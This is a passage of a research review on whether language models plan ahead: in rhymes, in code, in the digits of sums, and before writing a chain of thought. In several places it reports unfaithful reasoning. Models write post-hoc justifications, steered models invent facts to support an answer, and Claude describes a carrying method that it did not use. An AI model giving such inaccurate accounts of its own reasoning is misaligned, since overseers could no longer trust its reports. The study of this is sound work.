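Differences between the tests may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the wording of the second could suggest a rhyme, and even a small effect would push the rhyme rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and kept steering the model. The visible line and the steering both supply a rhyme sound directly, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Hanna and Ameisen's results for larger models still leaned in the direction that backward planning predicts. Qwen models probably shape the line toward the rhyme, but only slightly.

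The planned rhyme seems to shape the line mostly near its end. Maar and colleagues studied how Gemma2 9B continues "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the likelier continuation was "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" when the model was steered toward an "-ain" rhyme. They then ran the model without steering, replacing only the outputs of two attention heads with those from the steered run. Across four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next token.

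Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they influence the output only at certain positions, usually near the end. So even in a model where steering at the line break works, later positions also use information from the original rhyme word.

### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their test to short Python exercises, because Gemma-2 models saw a lot of code in training. They used the first 60 exercises that the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B solved. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The method could not classify the other 36.

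One exercise asked for a function that sorts pairs by their second element. The solution needs the code "key=lambda x: x[1]", in which the "1" selects that element. Before the model wrote the comma that precedes this code, a feature associated with "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its tests. The model needed some representation of the later code to choose the comma correctly, as with "an" before "accountant".

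Other cases were ambiguous. In one exercise, suppressing a feature that pointed to the later word "for" disrupted the code. But "for" also appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have been responding to the prompt and not to a planned word. Nainani and colleagues exclude such cases, so their count is conservative and could miss real plans that reuse a word from the prompt.

The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. In one failure, it had active features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it produce the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction training improves the choice between plans instead of creating the ability to plan. This example fits that explanation, but the planning exercises may also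 be harder, and the comparison covers only 24 exercises.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site in only one of 14 models. They disagree mostly because their definitions differ. The table compares the evidence on rhymes for three kinds of model.

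| Finding | Qwen3, up to 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sound at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | Yes, except in the smallest models | Yes | Not reported |
| Changing the line break changes the rhyme | No | Yes | Yes |
| The line break favours a particular word | No evidence | Some evidence | Yes, in about half of the poems |
| The words before the rhyme lead up to it | Slightly | Yes | Yes |

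Maar and colleagues accept the first and last rows as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui require the second row. Hanna and Ameisen count the first row as forward planning but also want strong evidence for the last row, which they don't find in Qwen-3. Nainani and colleagues look for a particular future word that affects the words before it, though not necessarily from the line break.

The test in the first row can't show that a model prepares anything, because changing the hidden state at "brick" to resemble "rain" is much like changing the first line itself. A model that ignores the rhyme until it has to write the rhyming word, and then looks back at the first line, would respond the same way. The test in the second row does separate preparation from looking back, and the two studies agree about every model family they share. Both find an effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and little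 or none in Qwen3 and Llama.

Nobody has explained why the models differ. Size alone can't be the reason, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger than Gemma-3-27B and don't use the line break. Google's models also differ from each other, since Gemma2 9B uses the line break and Gemma-3-12B doesn't. Tokenization may also matter, because Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine a comma and the following line break into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate. But Gemma-3-12B keeps them separate too and shows no handoff, so separate tokens are not enough to produce one.

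## How far ahead does a model look when it writes the digits of a sum?

With a rhyme, it is hard to say how early a model needs to have the word ready. With a sum, we can count the distance. A model writes numbers from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so the first digit can depend on columns that the model won't reach until later. Compare these two sums:

348 + 251 = 599

348 + 253 = 601

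In both sums, the first digits add up to 5 and the middle digits to 9. In the first sum, the last digits add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer begins with 5. In the second, the last digits add up to 11. The carry turns the middle 9 into a 10, which carries again, so the answer begins with 6. A model that looks only one column ahead when it writes the first digit can't tell these two sums apart.

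A carry rarely depends on digits far to the right. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never carries, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. If they add up to 9, the column carries only when it receives a carry from the column to its right. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so in long random numbers, looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time, and looking two columns ahead is enough 99% of the time. A model that looks only one or two columns ahead would therefore still get most first digits right.

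### The one-digit hypothesis

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look exactly one digit ahead. To state this precisely, number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let t<sub>i</sub> be the sum of the digits in column i and c<sub>i</sub> the carry that arrives there. The correct digit s<sub>i</sub> and the next carry are

s<sub>i</sub> = (t<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub>) mod 10

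c<sub>i+1</sub> = ⌊(t<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub>) / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Finding c<sub>i</sub> exactly can take a chain of steps all the way back to the last column. Under the hypothesis, the model uses only t<sub>i−1</sub>, the column immediately to the right. It doesn't know what carry that column receives, so it allows for the smallest possible carry, which is 0, and the largest, which is c<sub>max</sub> = ⌊9k / 10⌋ when there are k numbers to add. That gives two candidates for c<sub>i</sub>:

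⌊t<sub>i−1</sub> / 10⌋ and ⌊(t<sub>i−1</sub> + c<sub>max</sub>) / 10⌋

The model gets the digit right if the two candidates agree, and picks one at random if they differ. For both sums above, the candidates are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, so the model would begin with 5 or 6 equally often.

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, which makes more columns ambiguous. With four numbers the carry can be as large as 3, so any column sum that ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves two candidates. The table shows the accuracy that the hypothesis predicts for the first digit.

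| Numbers added | Prediction by Baeumel and colleagues | Prediction for random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

The columns differ because Baeumel and colleagues treat every possible column sum as equally likely. For two numbers they count 19 possible sums, of which only 9 is ambiguous. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, so 10% of columns are ambiguous rather than 5%.

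### Where the errors fall

Baeumel and colleagues tested three models that write one digit per token. On 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, with no solved example in the prompt, Mistral-7B got the first digit of the answer right 94.0% of the time, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 92.2%, and the 9-billion-parameter version 98.8%.

Overall accuracy is a weak test because a model can make mistakes for many reasons, so the researchers also built five sets of 100 sums that differ in where carries arise. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

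| Middle column | Last column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Carries | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 or more | Not specified | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | Carries | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| 9 | No carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them, when the middle column adds up to 9, but there are fewer than it predicts. A model that ignored the last column would treat the last two rows alike. If it carried in 70% of these sums, for example, it would get 70% right in one row and 30% in the other. Whatever share of the sums it carried in, the two accuracies should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, so these models do use the last column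 when they write the first digit, but not reliably.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does well in the fourth row because it tends to carry in unclear cases. If that were the whole explanation, the model would get very few sums right in the fifth row, but it gets 80% right. If it also used some information from the last column, that would explain this result and why its overall accuracy of 98.8% exceeds the 97.4% that they describe as an upper bound.

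Accuracy falls when there are more numbers to add. Baeumel and colleagues report that accuracy on the first digit stays close to the predictions without exceeding them, though they acknowledge that the models do worse than predicted with about eight numbers or more. In the first version of the paper, they report that Mistral-7B got the whole answer right 93% of the time with two numbers and 42% with four. Missed carries alone can't account for that drop. If the rule had the 85% accuracy expected for four numbers at each of three digits, and its errors were independent, it would still get 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or 61%, of the answers completely right.

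### What the hidden states contain

Baeumel and colleagues got the idea for the hypothesis from linear probes trained on the hidden state from which the model predicts the first digit. The probes could read that digit well and the middle digit to some extent. For the last digit, accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer of Mistral and Gemma-2, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models do not use the last column at this point.

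The probes were trained to predict the last digit, though, and the choice between 5 and 6 depends only on whether the last column carries. From the carry alone, a probe could get the last digit right 19% of the time, by guessing 0 when there is a carry and 9 when there isn't. A score just below 24% is therefore compatible with a model that represents the carry. A probe trained to detect the carry itself would be a better test.

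An intervention gives stronger evidence that the model uses the tens column when it writes the first digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, identified neurons in Gemma-2-9B associated with particular digits of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 = 578, where nothing carries, and replaced the activity of the tens-digit neurons in four layers with their activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column carries. With that carry, the first digit of the original sum would be 6 instead of 5. Over 200 such cases, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The search for digit-specific neurons had found no comparable group for the last digit, which suggests that the model processes that digit less at this stage. The experiment shows that the model looks at least one digit ahead,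 but it may look further, because it could represent a distant carry in some other way.

### A look ahead that fades with distance

A different hypothesis fits the five sets of sums better. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. It depends on all the columns to the right, but each column counts a tenth as much as the one before it:

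Φ = (next column) / 10 + (column after that) / 100 + …

Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the first digit of 348 + 251, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, which rounds down to 0. For 348 + 253, it is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, which rounds down to 1. If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, the model will often confuse these two sums but still get them right more than half the time.

The two hypotheses make different predictions for a sum such as 340 + 250. The middle column again adds up to 9, so a model that looks one digit ahead would have to guess. A model with a noisy estimate should make fewer mistakes here than on 348 + 251, because Φ is only 0.90. Baeumel and colleagues do not break their results down this way.

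Wen and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In the last layer, hidden states for columns with the same sum lay along a path ordered by Φ, and errors were most common when Φ was close to a whole number. This evidence is mostly correlational. States in the last layer determine the next token almost directly, so their position between "5" and "6" may partly reflect the model's uncertainty about which digit to write, whatever caused that uncertainty.

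Other work also suggests that the range isn't fixed at one digit. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, each handling carries of a different length.

### Several digits in one token

Llama-3 8B can fit up to three digits in a token, so it writes 599 or 601 in one step. It got the first digit right in 99% to 100% of cases in all five sets, including the two where the middle column adds up to 9. One forward pass can therefore produce correct digits even when a carry travels across all three columns. The model may have memorized some of these sums, since there are fewer than a million pairs of three-digit numbers.

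Tokens that hold several digits remove the problem within a token but not between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with six-digit numbers, whose sums Llama-3 writes as two tokens. The last digit of the first token, in the thousands place, can depend on a carry from the second token. The 70-billion-parameter version got this digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those where the hundreds column carried on its own, and 48% of those where it carried only because of a carry from the tens column. The researchers conclude that the one-digit limit applies regardless of the model's tokenizer or size.

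The drop to 48% fits a short look ahead, but this test is less informative than the one with three-digit numbers. The model got only 70% to 79% of the digits right even when nothing carried, so some of its errors had another cause. The test also included no set of sums in which the hundreds column added up to 9 and received no carry. Without that comparison, it can't distinguish a model that ignores the tens column from one that tends not to carry when uncertain.

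### Two paths in a single pass

A model can find several digits of a sum at once. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with the single token "95". One path estimates the size of the sum using features for numbers near 36 and near 60, which activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit using features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, which activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The answer 95 fits both the estimate and the last digit.

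Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. Neither path carries a 1 from one column to the next. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The last-digit features also work outside plain arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number, 36, and founding date. When the researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with features for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step within a single pass. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, but also activated later features that led to the correct answer, 27.

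Lindsey and colleagues traced these paths in their substitute network, so the real model may do part of the work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, explain addition in three mid-sized models another way. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and proposed that the models add two numbers by combining their helices. This account doesn't rely on carrying digits from column to column either.

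A model could work out that 348 + 251 is 599 and 348 + 253 is 601 by combining a rough estimate of 600 with the correct last digit. A model that writes one digit per token could do this before it writes the first digit, 5 or 6. But if it chose the first digit from the estimate alone, an error of 2 could put the estimate on the wrong side of 600 and make that digit wrong.

When the whole answer is one token, the model does all this work before it writes anything. Testing whether a model works out its output before or while writing it therefore requires an answer of at least two tokens.

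### Newer models

There seems to be no direct test of the one-digit hypothesis on newer commercial models. The closest is *AI-rithmetic*, in which Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model either lined up the numbers wrongly or made what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, carrying from a column that totalled 9 or failing to carry from one that totalled 10. Together, these two kinds of error explained 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

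Close carry errors resemble the errors in smaller models, but the category is too broad to test the hypothesis because a column's total includes any carry it received. A total of 10 can come from digits that add up to 9, plus a carry, in which case looking one digit ahead isn't enough. It can also come from digits that add up to 10 by themselves, which a model can detect by looking one digit ahead. With random digits, nearly half of close carries are of this second kind.

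Bie and colleagues also found that errors at different close carries are largely independent. If a model makes an error with probability p at each close carry, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This formula matched several models well, particularly Gemma 3 27B. A noisy estimate would produce independent errors near a threshold, but other mechanisms could too. Some of these models can also reason in text before they answer, so their mistakes may not come from a single pass.

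### Speakers and models

An English speaker who gives the answer "six hundred and one" faces the same mismatch as the model, because the first word may depend on the last column. Under a deadline, the speakers in Ferreira and Swets's experiment, like the model, began answering before they had finished adding, although their sums involved no carrying.

The speakers could choose when to start, and without a deadline they finished adding before they spoke. A model can't choose to wait, because every token gets the same number of layers, and the experiments of Baeumel and colleagues did not put it under time pressure. It also has access to the last column, since all the digits are in the prompt. A model's limited look ahead therefore results from what it learned in training, not from a strategy for saving time.

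Different training or a different format can change how far ahead a model looks. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication wrote a space before each digit of its answer. It learned to represent the incoming carry at that space, which gave it an extra position to prepare the digit. The study attributes large models' weaker carrying to training data that never forced them to learn a systematic method. Filler before the answer can also help some large models with sums. Baeumel and colleagues cite work in which models did better when they wrote numbers from right to left, because each carry was then available when they needed it.

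When a model gets the first digit wrong, the later digits often change too. The correct answer to 256 + 142 is 398. Baeumel and colleagues found that a model that wrongly begins with 4 tends to write 400, not 498. The later digits therefore depend on the digit the model has already written and are not fixed in advance.

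## Is the answer already settled when a model starts to write out its reasoning?

The steps in a chain of thought can shape the final answer, just as wrongly starting a sum with 4 affects the digits a model writes next. But models also write out steps for questions they could answer in a single pass, and in those cases the steps may be based on an answer the model already has.

A model's written reasoning can look the same whether or not the answer was settled beforehand. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked models whether sentences such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" are plausible. A model might write that Mbappé is a soccer player, that soccer players sometimes tackle with their studs up, and that the sentence is therefore plausible. It may have needed these facts to reach its answer, or it may have favoured "plausible" from the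 start and then written facts to support it. Cox and colleagues call it *post-hoc reasoning* when a model has determined its answer before it writes the first step.

### Three tests

Researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden state at the last position before the reasoning. They can also steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether the final answer changes. A third method, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, is to cut the reasoning short and force an answer. After each sentence of the reasoning, the researcher adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next.

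If the model has settled its answer before it starts to write, the probe should succeed, steering the early state should change the answer, and the forced answer should stay the same throughout the reasoning. If the written steps produce the answer, the probe should do little better than guessing, and the forced answer should change as the reasoning proceeds.

### Predicting the answer before the first step

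Cox and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four sets of questions with two possible answers. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the hidden state x at the colon. From 500 training questions per task, they computed the average state before answers that turned out to be "yes" and the average before answers that turned out to be "no". The probe is the difference between the two:

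w = μ<sub>yes</sub> − μ<sub>no</sub>

The probe's score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between x and w. The reported AUC is the probability that a question the model will answer with "yes" scores higher than one it will answer with "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

For each model and task, they also took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with either dots or a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to support the opposite answer. The table shows averages over the five models.

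| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | AUC of the probe | Answer changes with dots | Answer changes with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is something out of its time, like an iPhone at Iwo Jima? | +1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Is an action acceptable, like keeping things clean? | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
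| Does a statement follow from clues about the order of three objects? | +9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most. Cox and colleagues see a general pattern in which answers are less predictable when reasoning is more useful. But the pattern is loose, since reasoning helped about as much with sports, where the probes predicted answers much better. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, yet its answers were the most predictable, with an AUC of 0.878.

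The state before the reasoning predicts both Gemma 2 2B's correct answers and most of its mistakes. The models usually get these questions right, so a probe could often predict the model's answer by detecting only the correct one. Gemma 2 2B judged 81% of the actions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over both answers, a probe that detected only the correct answer would reach an AUC of about 0.81, but the actual probe reached 0.996.

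A model's choice between actions can also be predicted before it starts to write out its reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather, or responds without one. The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the model's internal state just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. A probe at the end of the reasoning matched the model's actual decisions almost perfectly, and the two probes' predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

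Some of these decisions need little thought. For example, a request in When2Call can come with no tools, and a probe can then predict the outcome by recognizing the empty list, without detecting any decision. In up to a fifth of cases, the early probe's prediction also differed from the final decision, so either the probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the decision.

The probes became much less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and were nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the model introduces uncertainty when it begins to reason, perhaps as a form of checking. The dip could also come from where they read the hidden states. The position before the reasoning has the same role in every response, but the position 5% of the way in falls on a different word in each response, and the hidden state there may mainly serve to predict the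 next word.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Its probes for multiple-choice answers performed near chance when they read a single position in the reasoning, but succeeded when they combined all positions up to that point. The early state also stays in the KV cache during the dip, so the model can still read it even if a probe at the current word finds nothing.

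### Steering the answer

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the hidden states in one layer while the model wrote. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. A large enough addition in any direction can change answers by reducing the model to guessing, and a model that guesses between two options will change its answer half of the time. With the control vectors, the share of answers that changed leveled off at about half.

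*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the probe's direction changed over half of the answers. It changed more answers than the control directions did for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly because the control directions affected them less.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models toward or away from a tool call in 100 cases for each combination. The table shows the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting when the models reasoned in writing.

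| Model and benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control direction, which separates true from false statements in a logic dataset, changed no decisions. This is good evidence that the direction for tool calls has a specific effect.

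But neither experiment tests the state before the reasoning on its own. Cox and colleagues added w only at later positions, including those where the model writes its answer, and they acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the answer token directly. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both the prompt and everything after it. Steering at the later positions could change the answer even if the model had settled nothing in advance. As with the line break in a couplet, a convincing test would change only the early state.

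One comparison suggests that the later positions, where the model writes out its reasoning, affect its decision. On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B toward calling a tool changed 62% of decisions when the model reasoned in writing, but only 29% when it answered without reasoning first. If the model had fully settled its decision beforehand, reasoning should not make that decision easier to overturn. The longer text may have given the steering more positions to act on, or the model may have followed its own steered reasoning.

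The steered reasoning often supported the new answer. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. With steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning changed when steering led Qwen3-4B to make a tool call on When2Call. They agreed in 58 cases, and in 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

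Cox and colleagues found similar inventions, such as a claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes the steps were correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement that limes are the cheapest implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing suitable premises takes intact reasoning, so steering can't just have damaged the model. Their own classification of a random sample of 200 wrong steered answers weakens this argument, because 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. That looks more like damage than like reasoning built to support the steered answer.

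Cox and colleagues found that steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in their study with special training for reasoning, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was still above 0.9. They speculate that such training makes the answer depend more on the written steps. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering experiment because its architecture requires a different technique, so steering may have failed because the method didn't suit the model, even if the answer was already settled.

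### Cutting the reasoning short

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Forced answer never changes | Tokens after the last change | Accuracy lost without any reasoning |
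|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four answers | 58.6% | 555 | 14.6 points |
| Give a short numeric answer to a math problem | 19.4% | 847 | 60.3 points |
| Write a search query | 53.5% | 148 | Not applicable |
| Choose a tool from a list | 97.7% | 647 | Not reported |

The average of 760 tokens fits the results Datta and colleagues got after smoothing out changes that lasted only a few sentences. Without smoothing, the average across the four tasks is about 550 tokens. The figures also seem to cover only queries whose answer changed at some point. If so, the tool-choice figure is based on about two dozen queries out of 1,000.

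The paper's title describes tool choice well, but not the math problems. In those, the forced answer changed in four out of five cases, and the model lost most of its accuracy when it had to answer without reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B depended on its reasoning even more. Its forced answer stayed the same throughout in only 8 to 10% of math problems.

Even so, the model didn't need all of its reasoning. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the current answer would be the final one, and stopped the reasoning there. On the math problems, this cut the number of tokens by 41% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. For these problems, the answer was open at the beginning but often settled well before the model stopped writing.

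### Questions that need the written steps

Boppana and colleagues compared easy and hard questions using two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recalling facts, while the harder set, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer. Questions in both sets have four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

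They tracked the model's final answer through the reasoning with a probe, with forced answers, and with a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the answer was evident in the text. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so the written steps seem to have contributed to the answers. Similarly, in the filler experiments, DeepSeek V3's intermediate values became readable only just before it wrote them.

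Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how fast the probe and the reading model improved. A difference in slope near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On MMLU, the probe could read the answers of the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, almost at once. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. One model can therefore be explaining an answer it already has while another is still working out the answer to the same question.

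When a model needs its reasoning, the answer often appears suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA. They discarded cases in which the model answered correctly without reasoning or gained little confidence from it. In the rest, they made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and located the largest jump in confidence, which they call the commitment boundary. Every trace has a largest jump, but in GPT-OSS-20B it was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

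On average, the boundary fell near the middle of the reasoning. In Gemma 4 26B it came after 13 to 23% of the tokens, depending on the task, and in GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the kind of model matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the questions were chosen. Scalena and colleagues discarded questions that a model can answer at once, which removed most of the easy ones that Boppana and colleagues' result depends on.

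They also changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about competition problems and checked whether it still gave its original answer:

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% keep the answer | 95% keep the answer |
| 50% | 27% keep the answer | 72% keep the answer |

The earlier steps matter, since wrong numbers there lead to wrong answers, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model couldn't correct the error. When they changed later numbers, the correct earlier reasoning was still available. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. That word is too strong, because making half of the numbers in this reasoning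 wrong can still overturn 28% of answers.

### A decision or a strong prior?

A model's early answer can match its final one without having determined it. Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 and then works it out on paper gets the same result twice, but still does the calculation. A model that is good at a task will also tend to get the same answer both immediately and by reasoning. The early state may therefore contain only a *prior*, a preference that the reasoning could confirm or overturn.

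On the anachronism questions, Gemma 2 9B's answers were almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning, with an AUC of 0.999. But when Cox and colleagues supplied reasoning that supported the opposite conclusion, the model changed its answer in 70% of cases. The early state made one answer very likely when the model wrote its own reasoning, but it didn't fix the answer regardless of the text. The answer was therefore not settled in the sense of staged production, in which later passes only read out the result.

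The answer might be predictable because of the question rather than because the model already prefers an answer. Cox and colleagues projected w onto the vocabulary and found words like "impossible", so they think the probes detect general concepts such as plausibility rather than a stored "yes" or "no". A model that detects something odd about an iPhone in 1945 will probably end with "yes, this is an anachronism", but it may reach that conclusion only as it writes.

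Jo's preliminary experiment hints at a preference that the reasoning sometimes overturns. It uses one model, Qwen3-8B, and one question, in which someone who wants a clean car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 responses, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Written reasoning hardly helped, and 85 to 100% of the answers were wrong under each of five system prompts. In one response, the model briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, then went on without settling where it was.

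Jo then used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Given hidden states from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. This fits a model that leans toward walking by default and occasionally corrects itself late.

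The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The 15 out of 22 result comes from just before the recommendation, when the model has often already written a good deal of reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 responses that recommended walking, and the rise from there was not statistically reliable. The unrelated texts are also a weak comparison, because a question about going 100 meters would make any reader think of walking. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. At positions where the recommendation had already begun, it named the right answer in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open-ended question about what the model would answer.

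A stable answer isn't necessarily well thought out, either. Datta and colleagues also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model got only 5.2% right, yet in 39% of cases its forced answer never changed. On questions this far beyond the model, the stable answer is probably a default guess that the reasoning never improved. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that when a preference becomes stable is a separate question from whether it is right. That study measures stability by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each possible answer, and does not claim that the early preference controls the final answer.

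### Can forcing an answer create one?

A forced answer shows what the model would output if it had to stop reasoning, which may differ from any answer it has already computed. The question is still in the cache, and the words added to force an answer give the model a few more forward passes to produce one. If the model can answer a factual question in one pass, it will do so wherever the researcher interrupts it, even if it had computed no answer by then. Unchanging answers to easy questions would then show only that the model could answer without writing out its reasoning, not that it had computed an answer before it began.

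The added text is also unusual for the model, which would not have stopped there by itself. In the middle of a calculation, it might repeat the last number it wrote. In multiple-choice and math tasks, Datta and colleagues found that the answer switched and soon switched back about three times per response. Scalena and colleagues treat confident early answers as hypotheses that the model considers and later rejects. They report that the same ones recur at similar points when the model solves a problem again, but intermediate results would recur in the same way.

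A probe avoids this problem because it adds no text. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA with probes and with forced answers, so forcing alone can't have produced the contrast. But a trained probe can predict the answer correctly even when the model only weakly prefers it.

Another solution is to let the model finish. A researcher can cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, have the model write the rest many times with random sampling, and count how often it reaches the same answer. If the answer is settled, nearly all continuations should reach it. Boppana and colleagues note that this resampling takes a lot of computation for large models with long reasoning. It also measures how likely an answer is rather than whether the model has represented it, so it would complement the probes rather than replace them.

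### Reading a chain of thought as a record

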